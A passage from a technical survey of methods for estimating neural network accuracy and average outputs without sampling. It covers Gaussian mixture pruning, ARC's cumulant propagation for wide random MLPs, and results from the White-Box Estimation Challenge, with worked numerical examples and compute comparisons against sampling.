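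They also prove that, as the spread of the inputs shrinks, the error falls with the fourth power of the spread, compared with the square for the linear shortcut. Halving the spread would cut the error by a factor of about 16 rather than 4. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The result would not help with the second-argmax networks anyway, because they have no biases, so shrinking their inputs leaves the shapes of the distributions unchanged. Kuang and Lin also have no formula for the attention step in transformers.

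### Starting from real images

Real images don't come from a known distribution, but one can still measure the mean and covariance of their pixels. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) does this for each class separately, approximating all the 3s in MNIST with one Gaussian and all the 8s with another. It then carries each class's mean and covariance through a network. Its image experiments use the activation function z + ½z² instead of ReLU.

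Their aim was to find out which statistics of the data a network uses to tell the classes apart. To test the role of means and covariances, they trained networks on these alone. The loss was the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the network's output and a target t for the class. If the outputs for a class have mean μ and covariance Σ, its expected loss is

(sum of the variances in Σ) + ‖μ − t‖².

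Nothing else about the distribution affects this loss, so we can compute it without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. The shape does affect accuracy, which depends on how much of the distribution lies on the wrong side of a boundary.

Networks trained normally on MNIST classified at least about 94% of the test images correctly. Those trained only on the class means and covariances did about 3.3 percentage points worse. Most of that loss came from replacing the images with Gaussians, because normal training on artificial images drawn from those Gaussians lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Propagating the means and covariances instead of running the artificial images through the network lowered it by another 0.9. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the networks trained on means and covariances did slightly better than those trained normally, with 37.6% against 34.8%,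 though both figures are low for that dataset.

Fischer and colleagues measured all these percentages by running the trained networks on test images, not by calculating them from the propagated Gaussians. The experiments show that means and covariances contain most of what a simple network needs to learn the task, but not that they can predict a given network's error rate on real images. That rate depends on atypical images, such as a 3 written so badly that it looks like an 8.

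An artificial task in the same paper comes closer to such a test. The inputs are points in the plane drawn from four Gaussian clusters, centred on the corners of a square. Clusters at opposite corners belong to the same class. Fischer and colleagues propagated each cluster separately through ReLU networks and compared the predicted distribution of outputs with the outputs on test points. The two agreed well, though somewhat less in trained networks and in deeper ones. The error rate on this task is the fraction of each class's output distribution that falls on the wrong side of zero, so it could be estimated from the predicted distribution. But they compared whole distributions, which can agree well overall and still differ in the small part that determines the error rate.

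Using four clusters rather than two classes matters here because the two classes have the same mean. In another task that Fischer and colleagues tested, the classes also have the same covariance. If we represent each class by a single Gaussian, covariance propagation then produces identical outputs for both. The estimated fraction of one class that the network gets right therefore equals the estimated fraction of the other that it gets wrong, so if the classes are equally common, the estimated accuracy is 50% for any weights. Networks trained normally on this task were right about 96% of the time, and networks trained from statistics nearly matched them once Fischer and colleagues included third-order statistics of the inputs.

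## Estimating accuracy with a pruned mixture of Gaussians

Covariance propagation with one Gaussian for each correct answer estimated the accuracy of ARC's hand-built network at 90.7%, but the network's true accuracy is 100%. Wu's bachelor's thesis (March 2025) instead uses many Gaussians, each representing the lists that share a correct answer and a pattern of active neurons. The method, called Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning, drops the least likely Gaussians to keep the number manageable. It works on second-argmax networks that are far too large for the exact sum over regions.

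Wu's thesis seems to be the first work to give an algorithm for a best guess of a neural network's accuracy. Wu believes it is also the first study of deductive accuracy estimation for neural networks, but two earlier works arguably qualify. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of their transformers in 2024, and Wu counts a constructive proof as a special case of a deductive estimate. In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) carried an input distribution through a ReLU network to find how likely its output is to meet a requirement. According to *BaB-prob*, they treated the neurons in each layer as independent, so their result is also an estimate. Since Wu's thesis, ARC has estimated the accuracy of the 10-weight and 32-weight networks much more precisely, but it analysed each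 network separately, whereas Wu's algorithm runs unchanged on any network in the family.

### Conditioning a Gaussian on a half-space

Suppose that the list x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and we want to keep only the lists with v · x > 0. The number v · x is itself Gaussian, with mean m = v · μ and standard deviation s = √(vᵀΣv). Let α = m/s and λ = φ(α)/Φ(α), where φ and Φ are again the standard Gaussian density and cumulative probability. Then

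probability of the half-space = Φ(α),

new mean = μ + (λ/s) Σv,

new covariance = Σ − (λ(λ + α)/s²) (Σv)(Σv)ᵀ.

Conditioning raises the average of v · x by λs, and the average of every other quantity moves in proportion to its covariance with v · x. These formulas are exact, but the remaining distribution has a sharp edge, so it is no longer Gaussian. Wu replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, then moves on to the next half-space. The product of the probabilities from all the steps estimates the probability of the whole intersection. Each step takes on the order of n² operations for a list of n numbers.

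This estimate can be very accurate. Suppose a point has two independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and we want the probability that it lies in both of two half-planes whose normals are 120 degrees apart. It lies in the first with probability ½. Conditioning on this moves the mean by 0.798 along the first normal and reduces the variance in that direction from 1 to 0.363. Along the second normal, the new Gaussian has mean 0.798 × cos 120° = −0.399 and variance 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.363 = 0.841. So α is −0.399/√0.841 = −0.435, and Φ(α) is 0.3318. The estimate is ½ × 0.3318 = 0.1659. The half-planes overlap in a 60-degree wedge, so the exact answer is 1/6, or 0.1667.

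Now suppose the normals point in opposite directions. No point lies in both half-planes, so the exact answer is 0. After the same first step, the Gaussian has mean −0.798 and variance 0.363 along the other normal, which gives α = −1.324 and Φ(α) = 0.093. The estimate is ½ × 0.093, or about 0.046. As in the hand-built network, the Gaussian that replaces half of a bell curve has 9.3% of its probability on the wrong side of the edge. A Gaussian with nonzero variance in every direction gives some probability to every half-space, so the method never returns zero, even when no point satisfies all the conditions.

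Repeating a condition causes the opposite error. Conditioning twice on the same half-plane should leave its probability at ½, but the method gives 0.454, and 0.436 after a third repetition.

The estimate also depends on the order in which we apply the conditions. Consider three half-planes with normals at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The middle one is redundant, because every point in both of the others also lies in it, so the exact answer is still 1/6. The estimate is 0.159 if we apply the middle condition last and 0.169 if we apply it first.

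The procedure works the same way as assumed-density filtering, which *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) traces to control theory in 1982. *Expectation Propagation* (2014) calls that technique's dependence on order its weakness. The remedy it describes, expectation propagation, returns to each condition several times, each time removing the condition's old contribution and recalculating it given all the others.

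Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, tested this remedy on Wu's problem of finding the probability that a Gaussian point falls inside a region with flat sides. The order made little difference. For rectangular boxes, the relative error rarely exceeded 1%. For other flat-sided regions, the method was often accurate but sometimes badly wrong, for the same two reasons as in the examples above: redundant conditions made the estimate too low, and probability that leaked past the edges of other conditions made it too high.

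Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on the probability of a square, which it gets exactly right if each condition appears once. When they repeated the conditions up to 1,000 times, the estimate fell further and further below the true value. Deleting the duplicates fixes this. But the estimate was still too low when they used many squares, each rotated slightly from the one before, even though every condition then affected the shape of the region. Revisiting the conditions would therefore make Wu's estimates less dependent on order, but might not make them accurate.

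### How the algorithm works

The algorithm describes the lists with a mixture of Gaussians. Each component has a weight, a mean and covariance for the list x, a correct answer, and a matrix A that gives the current values of the neurons as Ax.

The method begins with one component for each choice of largest and second-largest number, or n(n − 1) in total, which is 90 for lists of ten. It creates each component by conditioning the standard Gaussian on the n − 1 half-spaces that put those two numbers in the right order and all the others below them. The component's correct answer is the position of the second-largest number.

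The network then reads the first number, and the algorithm updates A as in the exact method. It applies ReLU to one neuron at a time and splits each component into two parts, one for the lists on which that neuron is active and one for the rest. Each part gets a new mean and covariance from the formulas above, and its weight is the old weight times the probability of its half-space. The two weights add up to the old one because Φ(α) + Φ(−α) = 1.

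Splitting at every ReLU would produce n(n − 1) × 2ⁿᵈ components for a network with d neurons. After each neuron, the algorithm keeps only the C heaviest components and rescales their weights to add up to 1. Wu normally sets C to 10,000. Haakon Robinson had similarly pruned small regions in 2021 to turn a ReLU network into a readable decision tree.

After the last number, the matrix W_oh A gives the logits. For each component, the algorithm conditions on n − 1 more half-spaces, one for each logit that the correct logit must exceed. The product of the probabilities from these steps estimates how often the network is right on that component's lists, and the weighted average over the components is the estimated accuracy. If the algorithm kept every component and computed every probability exactly, it would give the exact accuracy.

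Rescaling the weights amounts to assuming that the network is as accurate on the lists dropped by pruning as on the lists kept. This is in tension with ARC's rule against assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. A stricter version could give the dropped lists a default accuracy of 1/n. The choice matters little when the dropped components have little total weight. If they hold 1% of the total, dropping them and rescaling moves the estimate by at most one percentage point.

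The network applies ReLU nd times, and each time the algorithm conditions up to C components, using about n² operations for each. The running time is therefore O(Cn³d), as Wu states. Updating the A matrices takes on the order of Cn²d² operations, which is more than Cn³d if d is larger than n. Both figures are polynomial in the size of the network, while computing the exact sum takes exponential time. Halving C roughly halves the running time but makes the algorithm ignore more of the regions.

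With C = 10,000, pruning begins after the tenth of the 12 ReLUs in a network with three neurons that reads four numbers. In the 432-weight network, which has 16 neurons, it would begin at the seventh neuron while processing the first number.

### The error on a network that is always right

ARC's hand-built network for lists of two numbers shows how large the Gaussian error can be. The network has two neurons and four ReLUs, so the algorithm produces just 32 components and doesn't need to prune any. It estimates an accuracy of about 88%, if ties count as half right, but the true accuracy is 100%. Covariance propagation gives a closer estimate of 90.7%.

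Part of the problem is that the algorithm splits on the same boundary repeatedly. At the first step, the two neurons receive x(0) and −x(0), so splitting on the sign of one input also determines the sign of the other. The algorithm splits again anyway, which puts 7.8% of the weight on two impossible cases, in which both neurons are active or neither is.

The algorithm also gradually loses the ordering that it imposed at the start. In the component where x(1) is larger than x(0) and x(0) is positive, x(1) should be larger than x(0) with 100% probability, but after both splits on x(0), the Gaussian gives only 75.5%. Each time the algorithm applies a new condition, it replaces the result with another Gaussian, which blurs the boundaries set by earlier conditions. The ordering is the most important condition here because this network's answer changes exactly at its boundary, x(0) = x(1).

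Larger networks have more of these redundant splits. With 16 neurons and lists of ten, only two activation patterns are possible after the first number, which makes 180 real components. But the algorithm also gives positive weight to impossible components, and it would drop some components to make room for others. *BaB-prob* also splits on neurons, but it avoids some of this waste by not splitting a neuron whose bounds already determine its sign.

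### Results on trained networks

Wu tested the method on 16 trained networks that have three to six neurons and take lists of four to eight numbers as input. The smallest, with three neurons and four input numbers, had a true accuracy of 43.3% after ordinary training. The estimate was consistently too low by many percentage points.

When Wu adjusted the network's weights to raise this biased estimate, the true accuracy rose too, and the curves of estimated and true accuracy had nearly the same shape. The bias must therefore have stayed fairly constant as the weights changed. An estimate like this can help identify which changes will improve a network, even if it is too biased to measure the network's accuracy.

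The estimate was less reliable on some of the other networks. In five of the 16, training to raise the estimate lowered the true accuracy, by up to 3.1 percentage points.

The method is far worse than sampling at estimating accuracy. For the network with three neurons and four numbers, Cn³d is about 1.9 million operations. One run takes about 60 multiplications, so, ignoring constant factors, the same compute would allow about 32,000 random runs, which would give the sampling estimate a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

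### Pruning error and Gaussian error

The estimates could be too low because the method drops some components or because it replaces the rest with Gaussians. Wu does not measure the two effects separately, but the evidence suggests that the Gaussian replacement is the main cause, at least in the smallest network.

That network has 12 × 2¹² = 49,152 possible components, of which the algorithm keeps 10,000. Most of them cannot occur. Three boundaries through the origin divide the possible inputs into at most 2 pieces after the first number, 6 after the second, and 8 after each of the last two, which allows at most 2 × 6 × 8 × 8 = 768 activation patterns. With 12 choices of largest and second-largest number, at most 9,216 components can occur, so all of them would fit within the limit of 10,000. The algorithm may still drop some of these, because it also gives weight to impossible components,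 but it drops those with the least weight first. This seems unlikely to produce an error of many percentage points, whereas the Gaussian error alone accounted for 12 points in the hand-built network.

A few components can also be enough for lists of three numbers, since ten regions accounted for almost all of the accuracy of Wu's three-neuron network. Nobody knows whether a few are enough in much larger networks. For the largest network Wu tested, with six neurons and lists of eight numbers, the same kind of count gives an upper limit of about 4 × 10¹³ real components. That limit is high enough that many small regions could together hold a large share of the probability.

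Pruning has a measurable effect during training. When Wu lowered C, the estimate became a worse guide to the true accuracy. Wu attributes this to training, which then improves the network on the largest regions at the expense of the smaller ones. This could happen even if the dropped regions had little effect on the estimate for the original network, because training changes the weights without penalizing new errors there.

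Testing on lists of three numbers would isolate the error from the Gaussian approximation. A network with three neurons then has 3,072 possible components, so no pruning is needed with C = 10,000, and Girard's theorem gives the exact accuracy for comparison. Wu's comparisons of the pruning method with other training objectives use lists of at least four numbers.

If the Gaussians are the main problem, raising C will not solve it. Wu suggests looking for a family of distributions that can represent the edges of half-spaces better. Another suggestion is to pass information about the conditions backwards as well as forwards, as in expectation propagation. A third is to judge each approximation by how much it affects the final answer. Matching the mean and covariance treats errors alike everywhere in the distribution, even far from any boundary between right and wrong answers.

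### Why the task needs flat boundaries

The method can use a rule for correct answers only if the rule can be written as a manageable number of sets with flat sides. The conditioning formulas work because v · x is a single Gaussian number, so they do not apply to a curved boundary such as the circle x(0)² + x(1)² = 2.

A polygon of, say, 100 sides could approximate the circle, but its neighbouring sides would be nearly parallel. This is close to the case of slightly rotated squares, where Cunningham and colleagues found large errors. The set outside the circle would be harder to handle because it is not an intersection of half-spaces. The algorithm would have to cut it into several pieces and start a separate component for each.

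The number of pieces matters even when every boundary is flat. Finding the sign of a product of n numbers takes 2ⁿ starting components, which is more than 10,000 once n reaches 14, so the algorithm would have to start dropping some of them at the first neuron.

The network must also be linear within each component. ReLU guarantees this, but a smooth activation function does not, because no finite set of splits makes it exactly linear. Biases would be easy to add. They move the boundaries away from the origin, so the conditioning formulas change only in that m = v · μ becomes m = v · μ + b, where b is the constant term in the condition.

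## Adding higher-order statistics for wide random networks

Covariance propagation keeps the means and covariances of each layer's activations and discards the rest of their distribution. In a wide network with random weights, the discarded part is small, and an estimator that keeps some of it can be far more efficient than sampling. This result is about the average output of an untrained network, not the accuracy of a trained one.

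Applying a threshold to a network's output makes the average a probability. For example, if the last step replaces each output with 1 when it exceeds 3 and with 0 otherwise, the average is the probability that the original output exceeds 3. This probability still isn't the network's accuracy, which depends on the input as well as the output.

The result comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Michael Winer, George Robinson, Jacob Hilton and Paul Christiano of ARC (May 2026). The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each layer has n neurons, where n is called the width, and there are no biases. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point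 for training ReLU networks.

The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. This describes the typical network but can't distinguish one set of weights from another.

### Cumulants

The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cumulants are a series of statistics, written κ. The first-order cumulant κ[X] is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ[X, Y] is the covariance of X and Y. A third-order cumulant is the part of an average product that the means and covariances leave unexplained:

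E[XYZ] = κ[X, Y, Z] + κ[X]κ[Y, Z] + κ[Y]κ[X, Z] + κ[Z]κ[X, Y] + κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z].

The right-hand side has one term for each way of dividing X, Y and Z into groups. The same rule defines the cumulants of every higher order. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants of order three or higher are zero.

Suppose X and Y are independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and Z is their product. All three have mean 0, and any two are independent, so their covariances are also 0. But XYZ is always 1, so κ[X, Y, Z] = 1. Covariance propagation would miss this relationship.

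A single neuron shows how a third-order cumulant improves an estimate. When a neuron subtracts 1 from ReLU(z), where z is standard Gaussian, and applies ReLU again, covariance propagation puts its average output at 0.046 instead of 0.083. It ignores the third cumulant of ReLU(z), 0.326, which is positive because the distribution has a long tail on the right. The correction for the third cumulant is

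(third cumulant)/6 × (third derivative of the neuron's mean output with respect to its mean input),

which is 0.326/6 × 0.709 = 0.039. The corrected estimate is 0.085.

Further corrections don't always help. The next ones, which involve the fourth cumulant and the square of the third, lower the estimate to 0.074. Higher cumulants matter less in a wide network because each neuron adds up many activations. If a neuron adds n independent quantities, each scaled by 1/√n, the third cumulant of the sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the fourth in proportion to 1/n.

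### Hermite expansions

To carry cumulants through an activation function, the algorithm first writes the function as a series of polynomials. The Hermite polynomials begin 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. When x is standard Gaussian, any two of them are uncorrelated, so stopping the series early gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. For ReLU,

ReLU(x) = 0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x² − 1) − 0.017(x⁴ − 6x² + 3) + …

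The first three terms already account for about 98% of the mean square of ReLU.

If the input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the series uses (x − μ)/σ in place of x. The coefficient of the degree-k polynomial is σᵏ/k! times the kth derivative of the neuron's mean output with respect to μ. Wright and colleagues' series for the covariance of two neurons contains the same derivatives. The ARC team extended that series to cumulants of any order. Their formula is a sum over diagrams that show how the terms combine.

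### How the algorithm works

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some maximum order K. It starts with the input distribution, whose variances are 1 and whose other cumulants are all 0, then alternates between two steps.

A matrix multiplication changes the cumulants exactly. If y = Wx, then

κ[y_i, y_j, y_k] = Σ W_ia W_jb W_kc κ[x_a, x_b, x_c],

where the sum runs over all neurons a, b and c. The rule AΣAᵀ for covariances is the second-order case. An activation function requires the Hermite series and the diagram formula, and the algorithm keeps only some of the terms. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

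With K = 2, this amounts to covariance propagation. The computation grows quickly at higher orders. At width 256 there are about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are equal because a cumulant doesn't depend on the order in which its neurons are listed.

### When the same neuron appears twice

The algorithm described so far has an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. The error comes from cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. The simplest of these is the variance κ[X, X].

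The series for the covariance of two neurons after an activation function is accurate with only a few terms if the neurons are weakly correlated. Different neurons in a wide random network are weakly correlated, but each neuron's variance stays around 1 at any width, so cutting the series short makes every variance too low. The next layer adds up the variances of n neurons, and the errors don't cancel.

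The repair is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For variances, this gives the exact formula already used in covariance propagation. For higher orders, the algorithm calculates "power cumulants", such as κ[X², Y], in which every neuron appears only once but may be raised to a power. It then recovers the ordinary cumulants from relations like

κ[X², Y] = κ[X, X, Y] + 2κ[X]κ[X, Y].

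The algorithm needs a second fix when K is odd. With K = 1, it would track only means, but the mean output of a ReLU also depends on the variance of its input. Because the weights are random, every neuron in the next layer has roughly the same variance, about 2/n times the sum of the variances in the current layer. The algorithm therefore needs to track only one more number, that sum. For larger odd K, it tracks a similar sum of cumulants of order K + 1.

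When the ARC team tested the algorithm without these repairs, its mean squared error stopped falling as the networks got wider, so it could no longer match sampling. With the repairs, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the networks were wide enough, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, a higher K sometimes increased the error.

### What the theorems guarantee

A single run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, and its output has a variance of around 1. Sampling therefore needs 1/ε² runs, or about n²/ε² operations, for a mean squared error of ε². The paper proves two theorems about how cumulant propagation compares:

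- The basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², so it matches sampling up to a constant factor.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a modified version needs only time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling.

Both theorems hold the number of layers fixed while the width grows, and average the squared error over the random weights. They also require that ε shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though the ARC team believes more work would extend them.

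The faster version saves time by factorizing the highest-order cumulants, which means storing them as products of smaller arrays. Suppose the target is slightly below 1/n². Covariance propagation is no longer accurate enough, so the algorithm has to track third-order cumulants, and multiplying all n³ of them by the weights takes about n⁴ operations. Sampling also takes about n⁴, from n² runs of n² operations each. The faster version factorizes the third-order cumulants into arrays with about n² entries and gets the same answer in about n³ operations.

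Neither theorem gives the width at which the advantage appears, because the constant factors depend on the depth and on K. The ARC team conjectures that for a network with L hidden layers, the error, measured in units of the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Doubling the depth would then multiply the bound by up to 16 when K = 4. It would also roughly quadruple the compute needed for the factorized version, but only double the compute needed for a sampling run.

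### Experiments on random networks

The ARC team tested the algorithms for K from 1 to 4 on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. To find the true averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They compared each algorithm's error with that of sampling, given the same number of arithmetic operations.

At width 256, the factorized algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the algorithms at K = 4 performed worse than sampling. Results with GELU and tanh activations were similar to those with ReLU.

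Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with more evenly spread points, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The advantage of cumulant propagation in shallow networks is therefore not just due to comparing it with a crude form of sampling.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling. Most of the running time is spent on operations that make up a small fraction of the count, and the ARC team expects better code to solve this.

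### Intersections of random half-spaces

One part of the exact accuracy calculation is finding the probability of an intersection of half-spaces. ARC has also found a sample-free method for a similar problem in which the half-spaces are random. Given k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point x satisfies v_t · x ≥ 0 for every t.

Let h_t(x) be 1 if x lies in half-space t and 0 otherwise. The probability that x lies in all k half-spaces is the average of the product h₁(x)h₂(x)⋯h_k(x). The method starts with the constant 1 and multiplies in one half-space at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest in mean squared error. It then computes the average of the final polynomial exactly. The degree d is the largest integer for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², where n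 is the dimension of x and 1/ε² is the number of samples used by the sampling method it is compared with. For 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, d is 2.

Two half-planes whose normals are 120 degrees apart make a simple example. We can take x to be Gaussian, because only its direction matters. The best polynomial of degree 1 for the first half-plane is ½ + 0.399(v₁ · x). Multiplying by h₂ and averaging gives

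¼ + (v₁ · v₂)/(2π) = 0.25 − 0.5/6.283 = 0.170.

The exact answer is 1/6, or about 0.1667. Polynomials of degree 3 give 0.1671. When the normals point in opposite directions, the exact probability is 0, but polynomials of degree 1 give 0.091. The method works for random directions because, in many dimensions, most pairs are nearly at right angles.

According to ARC, the method is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. The difficult part was computing the polynomials quickly enough, which the researchers did by using Hermite polynomials. They have extended the approach to the permanents of matrices whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, and to the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula.

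ARC only sketched the algorithm in 2025 and promised the details later. It has since posted an article on general methods for "expectations of random products", a class that includes this problem. But the cones in a trained network's accuracy are not random, and ARC lists half-spaces produced by training as an unsolved case.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, invited the public to improve on cumulant propagation. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the network's last layer. AIcrowd multiplies the program's mean squared error by the share of the compute budget it uses, or by a set minimum share if it uses less than that. The lowest score wins. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in its announcement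 that it "strongly" expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The contest had three rounds. In each, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) introduced the deeper networks and $50,000 in prizes, on top of $100,000 for Phase 2. The extra depth favoured sampling. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

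Several of the published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used the same inputs for every network. Without biases, only the direction of an input needs to vary, so the design aims to spread directions evenly over a sphere in 256 dimensions. The full version has 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, and any two directions from different sets meet at either 86.4 or 93.6 degrees. Adding the opposite of every direction gives 66,048 inputs.

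Nygaard's mean squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a proof by another contestant, Kellen Heraty, that for an infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of points of the same size with nonnegative weights can do more than about 0.02% better than Nygaard's.

The method involves no randomness, but it is still inductive in Gabriel Wu's sense.

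Sample-free methods did worse. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one that extends the ARC team's algorithm with an approximation of the fourth-order cumulants that takes little compute. In the team's own tests, this reduced the error by 77% compared with tracking three orders. On the contest's networks, the method's error was still about four times that of ordinary sampling. The team's other entry used the 66,048 points and scored 18 times better.

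Deeper networks are harder to estimate because errors carry over from each layer to the next. According to jamesrahenry's summary of an analysis by the contestant trim_qewas, about 95% of the error at each layer came from the previous one. A Gaussian method given the exact means and covariances at every layer would have placed about fifth.

jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with sampling at several widths and depths, with equal compute. At a width of 256 and a depth of 32, the two were about even. But the comparison allowed sampling only 512 runs. With the contest's budget of about 65,000, sampling has about 127 times less error, while a method that calculates a fixed set of statistics gains nothing from extra compute.

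When Phase 1 closed, AIcrowd removed two entries whose errors were too low for any published technique to explain. This left ednacob in the lead, with an error about 18 times lower than that of ordinary sampling. As of mid-August, ednacob had not published a method.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant propagation would be more competitive. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, describes an entry that ranked around tenth in September, with code written by Claude under the contestant's direction. Its development shows what each order of cumulants contributes:

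| Method | Mean squared error | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| Covariance propagation | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| With third-order cumulants | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| With approximate fourth-order cumulants | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
| Final version | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

The final version has less than a fiftieth of sampling's error and uses a quarter of the compute, so its score is about 200 times better.

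The ARC team's factorized algorithm with K = 3 would have used 3.7 times the compute budget, because each ReLU layer creates new third-order cumulants that the algorithm has to carry separately through all the later layers. To reduce the computation, 504aldo compresses the older contributions, which become simpler as they pass through more layers.

Calculating the fourth-order cumulants took too much compute, so 504aldo approximates most of them as a multiple of the covariances. 504aldo fits the multiple for each layer to eight example networks, so the entry is not purely deductive. The third-order version doesn't need this step, and its error is already about 27 times lower than that of sampling.

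These figures come from the public leaderboard, which does not determine the prizes. Final results were originally due on 1 October 2026, after a rerun of each team's chosen entry on new networks. AIcrowd later moved the submission deadline to 17 October, and one contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The leading teams in September had slightly lower errors than 504aldo and used about 15% of the budget, but had not explained their methods.

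The results of the two phases nevertheless fit the ARC team's conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio was eight times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, which for K = 3 would make the error bound 512 times smaller. The Phase 2 ratio was also the same as in the ARC team's experiments with four hidden layers and a width of 256, where cumulant propagation did 10 to 100 times better. ARC's expectation that the best algorithms would avoid sampling looks wrong for the Phase 1 networks but much more plausible for those in Phase 2.

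### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation ignores high-order cumulants on the assumption that they are small. This is nearly always true for independent random weights, because a high-order relationship between particular neurons would require many weights to align by chance. Training, however, can produce this alignment because it adjusts all the weights together.

For example, suppose that ten neurons each hold +1 or −1 with equal probability. Nine are independent, and the tenth is their product. Any nine of the ten are then independent, so every cumulant up to the ninth order is the same as if all ten were independent. An estimator that tracks nine orders will put the probability of an odd number of −1s at ½. The true probability is 0, because the product of all ten is always +1. If the network's answer depends on whether the number of −1s is odd, the estimated accuracy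 could be wrong by 50 percentage points. Tracking all the tenth-order cumulants in a layer of 256 neurons would require storing about 10²⁴ numbers.

The problem arises even if training changes only the last layer. ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. Instead, ARC approximated the output, before its activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The estimator calculates the output's cumulants from the polynomial's coefficients, which it receives as advice. A second program could compile this advice during training. As of 2025, ARC had solved this only for hidden layers vastly wider than the input.

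For deeper trained networks, ARC suggests that similar advice, updated after each training step, could identify the few high-order cumulants that matter. The untrained network would be the base case of an induction, and the update would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

One version of the idea treats the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that cumulant propagation could handle the random part. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The structure would then appear in the scrambled numbers, and no simple description of the original weights would reveal it.

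The second-argmax networks also depart from the method's assumptions by being recurrent and narrow. ARC expects reusing the same weights to make even random recurrent networks much harder than random MLPs. The 432-weight network applies its 16 neurons ten times, so its ratio of depth to width is 5/8, five times the ratio in Phase 1.

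## Testing an estimate against sampling

Sampling can estimate the accuracy of any network we can run, so it is the natural baseline for a deductive estimator. Comparing their errors is fair only if both use the same amount of compute.

### Error at equal compute

The comparison starts with a reference value for the true accuracy, usually from a very large sample. For the 432-weight network, whose accuracy is 95.3%, a billion runs would give a standard error of 0.0007 percentage points. The reference has some error of its own. If it comes from N runs and the true accuracy is p, the squared difference between the estimate and the reference is on average

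(estimate − p)² + p(1 − p)/N,

so we subtract the second term.

Next, we count operations. One run of this network takes 2,880 multiplications. Each of the ten steps needs 256 to carry the old state forward and 16 to bring in the new number, and the logits need another 160. With a budget of B multiplications, sampling gets B/2,880 runs, so its mean squared error is

0.953 × 0.047 × 2,880/B ≈ 129/B.

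A deductive estimator that uses B multiplications matches sampling if its mean squared error is no higher than that of sampling with B multiplications. To match sampling, its typical error can be at most 1.1 percentage points with a million multiplications and 0.036 percentage points with a billion.

The crude deductive guess of 10% for this network takes no compute, but it is off by 85 points. A single run, which gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, is typically off by 21 points.

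ARC's researchers devised the estimator by studying the ten-weight network by hand. The count of a few dozen operations covers only their final formula, not that work. Leaving out the work is reasonable if the method also works on other networks, but not if they fitted it to one known answer.

### Why one close answer proves little

An estimator that ignores the weights and always returns 95% is off by only 0.3 percentage points on the 432-weight network, and sampling needs about 5,000 runs to do as well. Accuracy is even easier to guess for networks that rarely make mistakes. For the ten-weight network, an estimate of 100% is off by 1/13,000, which is also the typical error of sampling with 13,000 runs.

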